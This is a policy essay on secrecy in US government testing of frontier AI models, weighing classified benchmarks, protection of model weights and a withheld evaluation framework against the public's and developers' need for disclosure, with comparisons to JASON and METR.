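The US government has recently made its own AI testing more secret. *Trump order sets AI security benchmarks* (Mullick, 2026) reports that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 creating classified benchmarks for advanced models. The administration also reportedly told the Commerce Department's center to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (*Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, Hsiao, 2026).

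Some of this secrecy makes sense. To test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, evaluators may need questions and answers that should stay secret. NNSA tests Claude's nuclear knowledge in a classified setting for a similar reason. Publishing a benchmark also lets developers train on it, deliberately or not, which can make the scores meaningless.

Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, also need protection. A thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's safeguards, and nobody could take the copy back. This risk is mainly a reason to control access carefully. Reviewers can work on the developer's own systems without removing the weights, and they can publish a conclusion without revealing them.

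Hiding the rules of the review is harder to justify. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project requested the records and sued. The government produced 132 pages in September, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, thought the pages revealed the framework only "very partly." The administration later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

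This secrecy can be unfair to developers as well as the public. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* argues that a developer cannot meaningfully challenge a decision it does not understand. The article calls for a written explanation of the evidence, the reasoning and the standard of review, with only narrow redactions for national security. Developers should also be able to appeal to another government authority.

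JASON is a poor example of openness. Its meetings are closed, it does not publicize its membership and most of its publications are classified, so its influence is hard to assess, as the Federation of American Scientists observed in an article on Finkbeiner's book. Still, its 2007 summary on pits let readers follow the argument and see the argument's limits without any weapons data.

Public trust probably requires more disclosure for AI than for warheads, because ordinary people have to decide how far to rely on AI models at work and at home but never have to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. METR's November assessment, with its public list of withheld evidence, is a reasonable compromise for readers who trust METR. Other readers would need to see more of the evidence, and some of what would persuade them is also what a competitor or an attacker would most want.
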